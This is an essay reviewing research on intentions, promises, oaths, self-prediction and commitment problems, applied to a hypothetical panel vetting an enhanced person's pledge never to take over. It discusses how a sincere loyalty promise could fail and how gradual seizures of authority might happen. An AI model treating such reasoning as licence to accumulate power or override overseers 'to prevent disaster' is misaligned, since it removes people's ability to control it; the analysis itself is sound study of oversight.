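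Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experiments that succeeded in strengthening people's intentions. On average, the treatments raised intentions considerably, by 0.66 standard deviations, but changed behavior less, by 0.36.

The rest of the difference comes from how researchers express the results. A gap of *d* standard deviations between two equal groups corresponds to a correlation of *d*/√(*d*² + 4), which turns 0.36 into 0.18, the top of the experimental range. The same formula gives the 0.08 at the bottom from 11 exercise experiments, in which the treatments raised intentions by 0.45 standard deviations but exercise by only 0.15. These correlations measure how strongly people's behavior was related to which group they were in. They are lower than the 0.40 to 0.48 partly because the treatments changed intentions only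 modestly.

A fairer comparison takes the size of that movement into account. If intentions were as powerful as an r of 0.42 suggests, a rise of 0.66 in intention should change behavior by about 0.28. Behavior actually changed by 0.36, but the treatments did more than alter intentions. Some also made people more confident that they could do the thing. In 15 further experiments that hardly moved intentions (0.07), behavior still changed by 0.20. Subtracting these figures leaves a change in behavior of 0.16 for a change in intention of 0.59, or about 0.27 for each standard deviation. This calculation is crude, because the two sets of experiments may have differed in other ways, but the result is close to the 0.22 that remains after allowing for past behavior. Intentions probably influence behavior less than the simple correlations suggest, but more than the range of 0.08 to 0.18 does.

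The panel needs the candidate's intentions only to predict her conduct, not to cause it, so a high correlation due entirely to habit would serve just as well. But she has no habits in the situation that concerns the panel, because she has never had that much power. Conner, Wilding and Norman (2023), in *Does Intention Strength Moderate the Intention–Health Behavior Relationship for Covid-19 Protection Behaviors?*, surveyed 503 British adults twice, two months apart, about eight precautions, such as wearing a face covering. Past behavior predicted later behavior (r = 0.60) better than intentions did (r = 0.45). The panel has only the weaker predictor, the candidate's intentions, and intentions predict less well for people new to a behavior. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, report that intentions predict behavior best when people have a moderate amount of experience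 with it. With less experience, intentions tend to be unstable, and with much more, habit takes over.

### What widens or narrows it

People are less likely to carry out an intention if the behavior is difficult. Their own sense of the difficulty predicts this less consistently. In one review, only 9 of 19 studies found that intentions predicted behavior better among people who felt more in control of it. The candidate could find her promise very easy to keep for ten years and then extremely hard one afternoon, and she may not know in advance when that will be.

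Competing goals can also weaken the link between intention and behavior. Conner and Norman cite a review of research on exercise in which goal conflict had this effect in 6 of 9 tests. The candidate has at least two goals, keeping her promise and keeping people safe. They are compatible now, but they would conflict if she came to think that only a takeover could prevent a disaster.

Some of the evidence is more encouraging for the panel. People are more likely to act on an intention when they feel morally obliged to, when they expect to regret failing, and when the behavior is part of how they see themselves. A candidate who thinks of herself as someone who keeps her word meets all three conditions. However, Sheeran and Webb describe research by Peter Gollwitzer and colleagues in which people were less likely to act on intentions that served an identity they wanted if others had noticed those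 intentions, apparently because the recognition made them feel that they already had the identity. A panel that publicly thanked the candidate for her loyalty might therefore make her less likely to act loyally.

In the Covid study, Conner and colleagues also measured how strong people's intentions were. People with strong intentions felt certain about them, considered them important and morally right, and had thought and knew a lot about them. Strong intentions predicted behavior better than weak ones, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for how stable the intention was, how much priority people gave it and how far it conflicted with their other goals. Conviction seems to help because people who have it keep the same intention, give it priority and have few conflicting goals. If power changed any of those things, the conviction the candidate showed when tested would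 probably predict their behavior much less well.

### Stability, which one test cannot observe

The stability of an intention is the most consistent of these influences. Conner and Godin combined seven studies of health behavior in 2007 and found that the correlation between intention and behavior was 0.60 for people with stable intentions and 0.27 for people with unstable ones. Intention therefore accounted for about 36% of the variance in behavior in the first group and 7% in the second. Conner and Norman report that stability made a significant difference in 10 of 13 tests in research on exercise.

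In several of the combined datasets, people with stable intentions also had stronger ones initially, which may account for part of the difference. *Intention stability assessed using residual change scores* (2017) describes a study in which the effect of stability was no longer significant once the researchers removed some possible outliers. Even at 0.60, most of the variance remains unexplained. Still, stability has more evidence behind it than any other quality of an intention.

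Researchers measure the stability of an intention by asking about it at least twice and seeing how much the answer changes. A single test, even with a perfect detector, provides only one measurement, so it can't distinguish a woman who has been determined for ten years never to seek power over others from one who became determined last week. Inauen (2016), in *Intention behavior relations*, explains that one measurement mixes a person's general inclination with whatever is affecting her that day. Someone who has just found that she weighs a pound more than usual may report an unusually firm intention to eat less fat. Similarly, a candidate who has spent the morning hearing about the dangers of a takeover may report an unusually firm intention not to seek power.

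The panel could ask her whether her intention will change. Her answer would have some value, because in two studies intentions predicted behavior better when people felt certain about them (0.64 versus 0.41). But people can misjudge what they will do. Sheeran and Webb consider the measured stability of an intention a better indicator than certainty.

Testing her repeatedly before enhancement would be better still. According to the US National Cancer Institute, intentions generally predict behavior less well after more than a few months. But in one study of healthy eating, intentions that had stayed the same for six months still predicted what people ate six years later better than intentions that had changed. This is good evidence that a tested intention can last, but it comes from people whose lives presumably changed only in ordinary ways and whose intelligence stayed the same.

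A panel also could not copy some of the research on stability. In the Covid study, Conner and colleagues took the second measurement of intention at the end of the two months, when they also asked people what they had done, so it helped to explain behavior that had already happened. If the panel takes its second measurement after the candidate has gained power, it may learn that her intention was unstable at about the same time as it learns that she has broken her promise.

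### Whether loyalty is like exercise

An obvious objection is that betraying people is very different from failing to exercise. Sheeran and Webb describe an experiment in which 8% of healthy young participants forgot to carry out an intention after a delay of only five seconds, and 24% forgot when they had to divide their attention, but nobody forgets a promise not to take over. Exercise also takes time and effort, whereas keeping this promise means not doing something. Since only 3% of people who did not intend to exercise did so anyway, a sincere promise not to do something might seem far more reliable than a sincere promise to act.

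The objection is right that the panel should not apply the 51% figure to loyalty. But people who did not intend to exercise found it easy not to, because they mostly didn't want to. Loyalty concerns cases where breaking the commitment has become attractive, so someone on a diet is a better comparison than someone who dislikes running. Conner and Norman cite a review of experiments on attitudes in which getting people to do less of something, such as eating unhealthy snacks, was harder than getting them to do more of something.

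Several of the causes Sheeran and Webb list would also apply to a deliberate act. People have second thoughts at the moment of acting because they did not anticipate how they would feel. They give in to temptation and find reasons to treat the occasion as an exception. They also avoid checking their own progress, partly to keep a good opinion of themselves. An enhanced person who took over one decision after another, each for a good reason, might never decide to betray anyone, and she might not want to add up how much she controlled.

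### Promises that cost money to keep

Economists have tested promises more directly, by paying people to break them. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) describes an experiment in which one player decides whether to trust another. If the first player doesn't, each gets 5 dollars. If she does, the second player can either keep 14 dollars and leave her with nothing, or take 10 dollars and roll a die that gives her 12 dollars five times out of six. Before she decides, the second player can send her a message, and many use it to promise to roll. Nothing enforces the promise, and breaking it pays 4 dollars more than keeping it.

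Charness and Dufwenberg found that players who promised were more likely to roll. The economist Ismayilov ran a version of the game in which some of the messages never arrived. When the message arrived, 59% of the players who had made a promise acted in a trustworthy way, compared with 45% of those who had not. When it did not arrive, the figures were 39% and 11%. Players who promised were therefore 14 to 28 percentage points more likely to be trustworthy, but 41% of those whose promise reached the other player still broke it. Some of the difference may arise because people who already plan to roll have more reason to promise. This doesn't matter to the panel, because someone who promises is still more likely to be trustworthy than someone who won't.

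Nobody checked whether the players meant their promises. Some of the 41% who broke their promises must have intended to keep the money from the start, and a perfect detector would have caught them. The share of sincere promisers who broke their word was therefore below 41%, though nobody knows by how much. On the other hand, the players had to stay loyal for only a few minutes and could gain only a few euros by breaking their word.

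Why people keep promises also matters. Charness and Dufwenberg think people keep them because a promise raises the other person's expectations, and they would feel guilty about disappointing those expectations. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, tested this by secretly giving some players a new partner after the messages. Often the new partner had received a promise from somebody else and so expected just as much. Players treated these partners less well than partners they had personally made a promise to, and Vanberg concluded that people want to keep their own word for its own sake.

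This is fairly good news for the panel, because a person who cares about her own word has a reason to keep it even if nobody is counting on her. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* adds that the original results held up in a version where the experimenters could not tell who had done what, so people were not keeping promises merely to look good to them. Vanberg's result also gives the panel a reason to worry. If people feel bound mainly to those they made the promise to, the candidate may feel less obligation to a new panel that replaces the old one, or to the billions of people who were not present.

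The stakes were larger on the British game show *Golden Balls*, where two contestants each secretly chose to split a jackpot or steal it, after a conversation in which they usually assured each other that they would split. If only one chose to steal, that person took everything. Martijn van den Assem, Dennie van Dolder and Richard Thaler found in *Split or Steal?* (2012) that 53% of contestants chose to split, with jackpots averaging more than $20,000. The other 47% were willing to betray someone in front of a national audience, though this was probably easier because everybody knew it was a game.

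*Malleable Lies* (2019), a later study of the same show by van den Assem, van Dolder and Uyanga Turmunkh, examined how contestants worded their assurances. Contestants who chose wording that they could later interpret as true were less likely to split than those who promised outright. A contestant who says that she would like them both to go home happy may mean it, but she has not quite said that she will split. "I will never use this against you" is more explicit, though "against you" still leaves room for interpretation.

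### Oaths

Many professions use oaths, which are a more formal kind of promise. A meta-analysis of 124 results found that oaths and similar commitments made people more honest by 0.27 standard deviations, or perhaps only 0.14 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues later tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States to find out which ones work (*Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, 2025).

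Participants earned money in a sorting task and then reported their own income. They knew that 35% of the reported amount would go to the Red Cross as tax, so they could keep more by reporting less. Ten of the 21 oaths clearly raised the share of income that people declared, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. An earlier version of the paper, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (2024), shows how much cheating remained.

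| Oath | People who cheated | People who declared nothing | Tax lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 9.4% | 21.9% |
| Plain promise to give honest information | 27.5% | 8.4% | 18.1% |
| Same promise, "to earn the trust of my fellow citizens" | 28.8% | 9.5% | 21.2% |
| Promise to be honest when reporting income from the task | 18.5% | 4.8% | 11.6% |

The best oath nearly halved the loss of tax, yet almost one in five people who took it still cheated. The average effect across all the oaths was only 0.09 standard deviations. Picking the best of 21 oaths also exaggerates its effect, because the top result is usually partly due to luck. After correcting for this, Zickfeld and colleagues estimate its effect at 0.17. Most people were honest with or without an oath. As with the promises, some of those who cheated presumably never meant what they swore.

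The study's details are discouraging for a broad promise of loyalty. The appeal to the trust of fellow citizens had almost no effect. In its summary of the study, IESE Business School suggests that appeals to morality and social responsibility may have done so little because people reported their income in private, and that they might work better in public. The most effective oath named the exact act people were about to perform, but the panel cannot name the act that would amount to betrayal because it doesn't know what an enhanced person will be able to do.

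People who swore immediately before reporting their income were also slightly more honest than people who swore before the sorting task. With the plain oath, those who swore just before reporting declared 87% of their income and those who swore earlier declared 83%, compared with about 82% for people who took no oath. The comparison rests on a few hundred people in each group, and the effect of timing did not differ significantly between oaths. But the delay was no longer than a short computer task, while the candidate would have to keep her oath for decades.

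It may also matter whom the cheating hurts. *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* describes an experiment on business students who could gain by lying to a partner. Without an oath, 33% lied when the lie would cost the partner money, and 79% lied when it would benefit them both. An oath reduced the selfish lies by 70%. It reduced the mutually beneficial ones by only 14%, which could easily have been chance, although the students who told them seemed less happy about it. An enhanced person who breaks her promise because she is convinced that everyone will be better off is much like the students who told mutually beneficial lies. She may feel bad about breaking it but do so anyway.

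## Predicting one's own future feelings and choices

When the candidate promises never to use her intelligence against anyone, she is also predicting what having that intelligence will be like. She may be tempted to seek a position that nobody could take away from her. She may come to fear a rival program or resent colleagues who keep checking her work. She may also be right so often that their caution starts to look foolish to her. To say she would keep her word through all of this, she has to guess how strong each feeling would be and what she would do while she had it.

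One could object that a promise is a decision, and that people make their decisions rather than predict them. A woman who says "going by my record, I will probably keep my word" seems to treat her own conduct as something outside her control. The philosopher Stephen White (2020), in *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, defends such predictions against the charge that they evade responsibility. He thinks imperfect people have a duty to manage themselves, and so must take account of how they predictably go wrong. If he is right, the candidate should both resolve to keep the promise and tell the panel honestly how likely that is.

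### How bad people expect to feel

Predicting how one will feel in a future situation is called affective forecasting. *Affective forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) reports that people often overestimate how intense their emotional reactions will be and how long they will last, an error known as the impact bias. One cause is that they think only about the event. A football fan who imagines her team winning forgets that she will also have a deadline at work that week. Another cause is that people make sense of what happens to them, and recover, faster than they expect.

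*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) argues that people are mostly unaware of their "psychological immune system", the paper's term for the processes that soften bad feelings. In six studies, participants overestimated how long they would feel bad after events such as a breakup, a lost election or the failure to get tenure. In one study, some participants read a summary of a newspaper article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article. Others read the whole article, answered two questions about how well written and how absorbing it was, and then reported feeling less bad than the first group had predicted.

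"I could never live with myself" is a forecast of this kind. The candidate may mean it and still be wrong about how long the guilt would last.

### Choosing in one state for another

The economist George Loewenstein has studied a different error, which he calls the hot–cold empathy gap. Calm people underestimate how much hunger, pain, fear or craving will affect what they do. They also overestimate how willing they would be to embarrass themselves in public when the performance is hypothetical or far off. A candidate may have the same trouble predicting whether she would tell a room of colleagues she admires that their plan amounts to a takeover.

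Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, fit such errors into a single model. They think people usually know which way their wants will change but underestimate how much. Their clearest evidence is an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, who asked office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later. The workers chose either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when they were hungry, and the snack was due at one of those two times.

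Of the hungry workers choosing a snack for an afternoon when they would be hungry, 78% picked an unhealthy one, such as a chocolate bar. Of the full workers choosing for a time when they would be full, 26% did. If those figures reflect people's real preferences in each state, workers whose hunger was going to change mispredicted what they would want, despite decades of experience of being hungry. Full workers choosing for a hungry afternoon picked unhealthy snacks too rarely (56%, compared with 78%), and hungry workers choosing for just after lunch picked them too often (42%, compared with 26%).

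In the model, a person in her present state predicts how much she will value something in a future state, and her prediction falls between the true future value and the present one:

predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility in the future state + α × utility in the present state

Utility measures how much a person values something, and α, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how strong her projection bias is. She predicts her future wants correctly if α is 0 and assumes they will be the same as her present ones if α is 1.

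Loewenstein and colleagues use the model to explain many of the overestimates attributed to the impact bias. The two ideas seem to conflict, since the model implies that people underestimate changes in themselves, while Wilson and Gilbert think that people overestimate their reactions. But the first error can cause the second. People who were not on dialysis predicted that life on it would rate 0.39, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health, while dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. The healthy people imagined dialysis as it would feel to someone who was not used to it. They underestimated how much they would adapt, and therefore overestimated how bad they would feel.

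### How a sincere prediction can fail

Suppose that keeping faith with the panel is worth 10 to the candidate, now and later (all the numbers in this example are invented). The pull of power is worth 2 to her now. Once she is enhanced and could take control, it will be worth 14. Her α is 0.6, so she predicts a pull of

0.4 × 14 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.6 + 1.2 = 6.8

Since 6.8 is less than 10, she concludes that she will stay loyal. She tells the panel so, believes it, and passes. Later the pull turns out to be 14, so she breaks her word. She never lied or changed her mind about how much loyalty matters to her. She had even expected power to become more than three times as attractive as it was when she made the promise.

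A weaker bias would also have misled her. Her predicted pull is 14 − 12α, which is less than 10 if α is greater than one third. The snack experiment gives a rough idea of how large α can be. The full workers' choices were 22 percentage points short of the 52-point difference between being full and being hungry, which suggests an α of about 0.42. For the hungry workers, the figure is 16 out of 52, or about 0.31. Percentages of people choosing chocolate are not utilities, and nobody has measured α for power. Still, the candidate resembles the full workers, because she is predicting a craving she doesn't have yet, and an α of 0.42 would be enough to mislead her.

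A stronger temptation would not necessarily mislead her more. With α at 0.6, she is sincerely wrong if the later pull is between 10 and 22. Above 22, her prediction exceeds 10 even though the bias shrinks it, so she foresees giving in and can't honestly make the promise. The perfect detector would therefore reject candidates whose temptations are strong enough for them to foresee giving in, and pass those facing moderate ones. This result relies on the model's assumption that the candidate knows what situation she will be in, but some experiences may be impossible to imagine in advance.

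Her attachment to the panel may change too. If staying loyal will be worth only 4 to her once her gratitude fades, she predicts a value of 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 7.6, which still exceeds the predicted pull of 6.8. The bias can also make a reliable person look unreliable. Someone who has just quarreled with the panel might feel a pull of 18 that will soon fall to 2. She predicts a pull of 11.6, honestly says she can't promise anything, and loses her place, although she would have stayed loyal.

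Owning something also makes people want to keep it. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who owned a coffee mug asked $6.37 for it on average, while people who did not own one offered $1.85. The would-be buyers guessed that the owners would ask $4.39. In another experiment, people who only imagined owning a mug predicted a lower selling price than they asked once they had it. The panel should keep this in mind if the candidate promises to hand back her authority when the work is finished, because she makes that promise before she knows how much she will want to keep it.

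### Predicted and actual generosity

The psychologists Nicholas Epley and David Dunning compared what students said they would do with what students did. Dunning's *The paradox of knowing* (2013) summarizes several of these studies. Cornell University News Service's *Americans aren't as nice as they think they are* (2001) describes another, in which students could give away some of the $5 they had earned for taking part.

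| Situation | Prediction about oneself | Prediction about others | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Buying a daffodil for a cancer charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating with a partner in a game where betrayal pays | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Donating from a $5 fee | about $2.50 | $1.80 | $1.53 |

The students were fairly accurate about other people but judged themselves much too favorably. Some of the samples were small, and the total donations in the last study imply that only 13 people made the real decision. But the errors are large and all in the same direction.

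Dunning thinks people accept that circumstances constrain others but regard their own conduct as a product of their intentions. In one study, students estimated they were about 90% likely to help someone pick up a spilled jigsaw puzzle, whether they were alone or in a group of three. They thought being in a group would reduce other people's helping from 72% to 50%. When the researchers staged the accident, being in a group reduced helping from 50% to 23%. The students understood how a group affects people but exempted themselves. A candidate could similarly read many books about how power corrupts, agree with all of them, and not change her prediction of her own behavior.

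This overconfidence is not universal. Balcetis, Dunning and Miller (2008), in *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?*, found that people from cultures that emphasize the group predicted their own generosity more accurately than people from individualist ones. At a summer school on Mallorca, British children gave away many fewer candies than they had predicted a week earlier, while Spanish children gave away about as many as they had predicted.

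How the question is asked may also matter. *People Are More Skeptical of Others' Public Virtue Motivations than Their Own* (Law, Wylie and colleagues, 2025) reports that this difference appeared when people judged themselves and others separately, but disappeared when they compared the two directly. So a panel might get a more sober answer by asking the candidate whether she is more trustworthy than the other finalists than by asking whether she is trustworthy.

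Some of the students may have said what sounded good without believing it. That is unlikely to explain everything, because people also make overoptimistic predictions when they have little to gain by lying.

### Too much weight on present intentions

Derek Koehler and Connie Poon argue that people judge how likely they are to do something by how strongly they intend to do it, which is easy to tell, and adjust too little for everything else that affects their behavior. Studies of the intention–behavior gap show that intentions are only a moderately good guide to what people do.

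*On the psychology of self-prediction* (Poon, Koehler and Buehler, 2014) reports interviews with shoppers leaving a hardware store with supplies for a home or garden project. On average they put their chances of finishing within 30 days at 92%, and 75% later said they had finished. Among those who had been 100% certain, the figure was 85%. In a telephone survey about projects people had not yet begun, the average prediction was 67%, but only 31% had finished after three months. People over 40 predicted no more accurately than younger people.

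Asking people about possible obstacles first did not lower their predictions, although Poon and colleagues had expected that some people forget about obstacles. Looking back, people also did not rate the obstacles as more important than they had beforehand. The predictions were wrong because they rose more steeply with the strength of people's intentions than the rate of completed projects did, so in the telephone survey, people with the strongest intentions overestimated most. Among the hardware shoppers, the same difference was too small to rule out chance, perhaps because nearly 80% gave their intentions the top rating.

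In an earlier experiment, Koehler and Poon asked people how likely they were to take part in an online survey to help a student. Some learned that their help was crucial, and others only that it would be useful. People in the first group reported stronger intentions and predicted that they were more likely to take part, but they were not much more likely to do so. A reminder shortly before the survey had little effect on predictions but a substantial effect on participation.

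An interview for enhancement would probably resemble the "crucial" condition. The panel would explain that billions of lives depend on the candidate's loyalty, and she would leave with a stronger intention to be loyal and more confidence that she will act on it. The experiment suggests that her confidence is weaker evidence of future loyalty than the panel thinks. Practical arrangements that make the promise easier to keep might help more, though perhaps neither she nor the panel would expect them to.

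Confidence in their own self-control can also lead people into temptation. *Restraint Bias*, a forum post, describes smokers trying to quit who overestimate their control over their impulses. The most confident smokers are the most likely to put themselves in tempting situations, and therefore to relapse. A candidate who is sure that power would not affect her has less reason to ask for limits on her power.

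### Expected outrage

Loyalty to the public may depend on whether enhanced people would object to each other's conduct. *People overestimate their reactions to racism* (Yong, 2009) describes the best-known evidence on how well people predict such objections, an experiment by Kerry Kawakami and colleagues. Each of 60 volunteers, none of them Black, sat in a room with a white actor and a Black actor. The Black actor bumped the white actor's knee on his way out. The white actor then said nothing, made a racist remark or used a racist slur. Afterward, the volunteer chose one of the two actors as a partner for a word task. Another 60 volunteers only heard about the events and predicted how they would react.

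The people making predictions expected the racist comments to upset them badly, and between 10% and 20% thought they would choose the white partner. The people in the room were no more distressed than those who had heard no comment, and 63% chose him. Watching a video of the scene did not make predictions more accurate. The figures in *Why racial prejudice persists*, a Yale Alumni Magazine article, differ slightly, but the gap is as large. Kawakami, Karmali and Vaccarino (2019) review later research in *Confronting intergroup bias* and conclude that people often overestimate how much acts of prejudice will affect them.

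Yong mentions that the people making predictions may have given the answer society expects. But many probably believed they would shun a racist, because they thought they would be angry, and they weren't.

### Are the forecasts really so poor?

The psychologist Linda Levine and her colleagues think that researchers have made people's emotional forecasts look worse than they are. In a typical experiment, participants imagine an event, such as their candidate losing an election, and predict how they will feel "in general" some days later. After the event, they rate how they feel in general, and the researcher does not mention the election. In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) suspected that many participants misunderstand the first question and, having just imagined the election, predict how they will feel when they think about it.

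When students were asked to predict how they would feel in general after a bad exam grade, up to 63% later said they had taken the question to be about the moments when they would be thinking of the grade. Clearer wording reduced the misunderstanding and made the predictions less extreme. When students were asked to predict, and later report, their feelings about the event itself, their predictions were quite accurate, both for an exam and for the 2008 US presidential election.

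Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies. People had overestimated their future feelings by 0.80 standard deviations when researchers asked them, after a delay, how they felt in general, but the average error was almost exactly zero when researchers asked right after the event how they felt about it.

Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that this analysis left out many contrary studies and misclassified others. They calculated that people overestimated even their immediate feelings about an event by 0.35 to 0.50 standard deviations. They particularly objected to Levine and colleagues treating a pause of a few minutes as a delay, since participants would surely still be thinking about the event.

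Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, answered with a version of the experiment that used the article about a child's death. People who had read only the summary predicted, on average, that their bad feelings would rate 4.92 on a 9-point scale. People who rated their feelings as soon as they finished the article averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different. The average was 3.41 after the two questions about the writing, and 2.93 after a dull two-minute video. The original finding held up, but much of the gap between predicted and actual feelings appeared within a few minutes of finishing the article.

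The most careful attempt to resolve the dispute over the impact bias is *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings* (Lench, Levine and colleagues, 2019), which followed 643 students receiving exam grades and 706 Americans after the 2016 election. People predicted the intensity of their feelings about the event fairly well. They were less accurate about how often they would have those feelings and how the event would affect their mood, and they overestimated the effect on mood more as time passed. As of 2026, the best summary still seems to be that the impact bias is real for people's general state of mind, weaker or absent for what they feel when they are focused on an event, and often exaggerated by ambiguous questions.

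This is modestly good news for the panel. If the candidate says that she would be furious to see a colleague overruled by fools, she may well be right about how furious she would be. But the same article cites cases in which people underestimated their feelings because they had not pictured some vivid detail, such as the smell of baking cookies. Ambiguous questions also cannot explain the results of the studies of conduct. Kawakami's volunteers may have misunderstood a question about their mood, but probably not one about which of two people they would pick as a partner.

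### When people behave better than they predicted

People can also underestimate how well they will behave. In *Are We More Moral Than We Think?* (Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould, 2011), students in Toronto did 15 tedious sums and could earn $5 by getting at least ten right. The experimenters told them that, because of a software glitch, pressing the space bar would reveal the answer, and let them believe that nobody would know if they pressed it. On average, the students cheated on 0.96 of the 15 problems. Other students, who saw the same problems and said for each one whether they would cheat, predicted that they would cheat on an average of 4.82.

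The comparison involved only 39 people, but a pilot study with 127 found a gap of about the same size. Sensors recorded stronger bodily reactions in the students who could really cheat than in those who were only imagining it. Teper and colleagues argue that the emotions people feel when they face a real moral choice can make them behave better, and that people making predictions underestimate those emotions because they don't fully feel them yet. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap because it relies on correlations in a small group.

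The Toronto researchers do not think their result contradicts Epley and Dunning's. They argue that people are bad at predicting how emotional they will be, and that emotion can make conduct better or worse. Nobody has established when it has each effect, so the difference between the two sets of findings remains unexplained. One plausible reason is that the Toronto students had to do something plainly dishonest to behave badly, whereas people who bought no daffodil only had to walk past.

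### Expecting to stay the same

The candidate has to predict her future values as well as her feelings. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied such predictions in *The End of History Illusion* (2013), with more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values and tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much theirs would change over the next ten. At every age, people predicted much less change than others their age reported. People also said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favorite band in ten years, but only $80 to see a band now that had been their favorite ten years earlier.

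One of critics' two main objections is that people may misremember their past selves and exaggerate how much they have changed, in which case their predictions could be right. Quoidbach and colleagues could answer this better for personality than for values, because a separate survey had tested the personalities of the same American adults about ten years apart. Those adults had changed more than people predicted.

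The other objection is statistical. Suppose a woman rates the importance of tradition to her at 5 out of 7, and in ten years her rating is equally likely to be 4 or 6. Her best guess is 5, so she predicts no change, although her rating is certain to change by one point. She is under no illusion. A group of such people would predict less change than people like them report, even if everyone's memory were perfect.

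The dispute is not settled, but the statistical objection does little to reassure the panel. The candidate can sincerely say that she will care about other people's safety as much as she does now if that is her best guess. That guess may be reasonable and still leave a large chance that she will care less. Even with a perfect detector, the panel won't learn how wide the range of possible futures is unless it asks her.

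### Which errors threaten the promise

Projection bias is the most dangerous of these errors for the panel. The candidate makes her promise when she is calm and has little power, which is when she is most likely to underestimate the pull of having more power. Giving too much weight to present intentions has the same effect, and is probably worst among the determined people the panel most wants to choose.

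The impact bias could strengthen or weaken the candidate's loyalty. If she overestimates how long she would feel guilty after a betrayal, the mistake could keep her loyal, because when temptation comes she will decide according to how guilty she then expects to feel. That protection may end with her first small betrayal, if she discovers that the guilt mostly passes in an afternoon, which would make the next betrayal easier. She may also overestimate how happy power would make her, or how miserable she would be without it, and those mistakes would add to the temptation from the beginning.

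The results from the students in Toronto are the best reason to think that some people will prove more loyal than they predict. A candidate who doubts herself may find, when the moment comes, that she can't go through with a betrayal. This would help most if she felt that what she was about to do was a betrayal. An enhanced person who believed she was preventing a disaster might feel no guilt, and her fear and anger would then push her to go ahead.

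Most of the evidence on conduct suggests that people overpredict their own good behavior, so the panel should treat a sincere promise as somewhat too optimistic. It is unclear by how much. The gap between prediction and behavior was 17 percentage points for people who already had paint in the car and 40 for people asked about daffodils, and no one in these studies was predicting how they would behave with a mind they did not yet have.

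## Promises that lose their force when power shifts

Suppose the candidate makes none of these mistakes. She knows exactly what she wants and will want the same things for the rest of her life. Her promise could still fail, because what she does also depends on what she can do, and enhancement changes that. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem: an honest promise is not credible because the person making it will later gain by breaking it.

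### An honest offer of half

In an example with invented numbers, two parties share something worth 1, and one of them is about to become much stronger. She offers to split it equally and permanently. The offer is honest, since she would rather have half than fight, and she would sign a binding contract if a court could enforce it, but none will be able to. Once she is strong, she will be able to take 0.8 and lose 0.1 in the process, leaving her with 0.7. Keeping to the split would give her 0.5, so if she cares only about her share, she will break it.

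She always wanted the largest share she could get after costs, and when she made the offer, half was the best she could hope for.

The other party can work this out and expects to end up with 0.2. Suppose it can still stop her from becoming stronger, but only by wasting a fifth of the total, which leaves each of them with 0.4. It will stop her because 0.4 is more than 0.2, although both would have preferred the equal split. According to Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, states in this position would both like the rising state to guarantee its restraint, but both know the guarantee would be worthless once that state was dominant. The rising party could offer terms she would later have no reason to break, but they would have to give her at least 0.7. The other party would then get at most 0.3, which is less than the 0.4 it gets by stopping her.

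For the equal split to last, the penalty for breaking it would have to rise from 0.1 to more than 0.3, or the share she could seize would have to fall from 0.8 to less than 0.6, assuming the other stayed the same. Learning more about what she wants today would not change the penalty or the share.

The perfect detector would confirm that the candidate wants the equal split and would accept a binding contract. But if she has thought ahead, she can't sincerely promise to keep to a split nobody can enforce, and the detector would show that she was lying if she tried. So it protects the panel against a candidate who foresees her own betrayal. To foresee it, though, she has to know how strong she will be, and nobody knows what an enhanced person will be able to do. A candidate could understand her own values perfectly, assume that seizing more than her share would always be more trouble than it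 was worth, and promise in good faith.

### What a lie detector could have done in 1914

The best-known analysis of commitment problems is about war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states fight when war is so destructive that some settlement would nearly always leave both sides better off.

One of his answers is that leaders know more than their rivals about their own strength and resolve, and have reason to misrepresent both. A state that seems eager to fight gets better terms, so its rivals discount what it says. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A perfect lie detector would have helped Berlin judge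 whether Russia meant it.

Another of Fearon's answers is the commitment problem, in which bargains can fail even when states understand each other's motives completely and those motives never change. German leaders in 1914 were also afraid of how strong Russia was becoming, and Russia might have wished to reassure them by promising not to press Austria too hard in the Balkans. Fearon thinks the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. A stronger Russia could have asked for more, and Austria would have had to give way. Russia would therefore have been tempted to ask even if it had no wish for conquest, and knowing the Tsar's mind would not have removed that temptation.

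In Fearon's account, the weakening state mainly fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, rather than a later attack. The panel could lose in the same way, without any dramatic betrayal. An enhanced person might ask for a little more authority each year, and each time the panel might decide that refusing her would be worse than agreeing.

People often keep promises because they expect to deal with each other again. Fearon uses the example of two gunslingers to explain why this may not help. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. However long they expect to be neighbors, neither can rely on punishing a betrayal later, because the one who is betrayed will be dead. A takeover that nobody could reverse would also leave its victims unable to punish the betrayal. Smaller betrayals could still be punished, and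 an enhanced person who still needed other people's cooperation would have ordinary reasons to keep her word.

### How fast the balance changes

Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same mechanism in models of coups, democratic transitions and long civil wars. A side that is weak now has to placate a side that is strong now, partly with promises about the future. Once the weak side becomes strong, it may prefer not to keep those promises.

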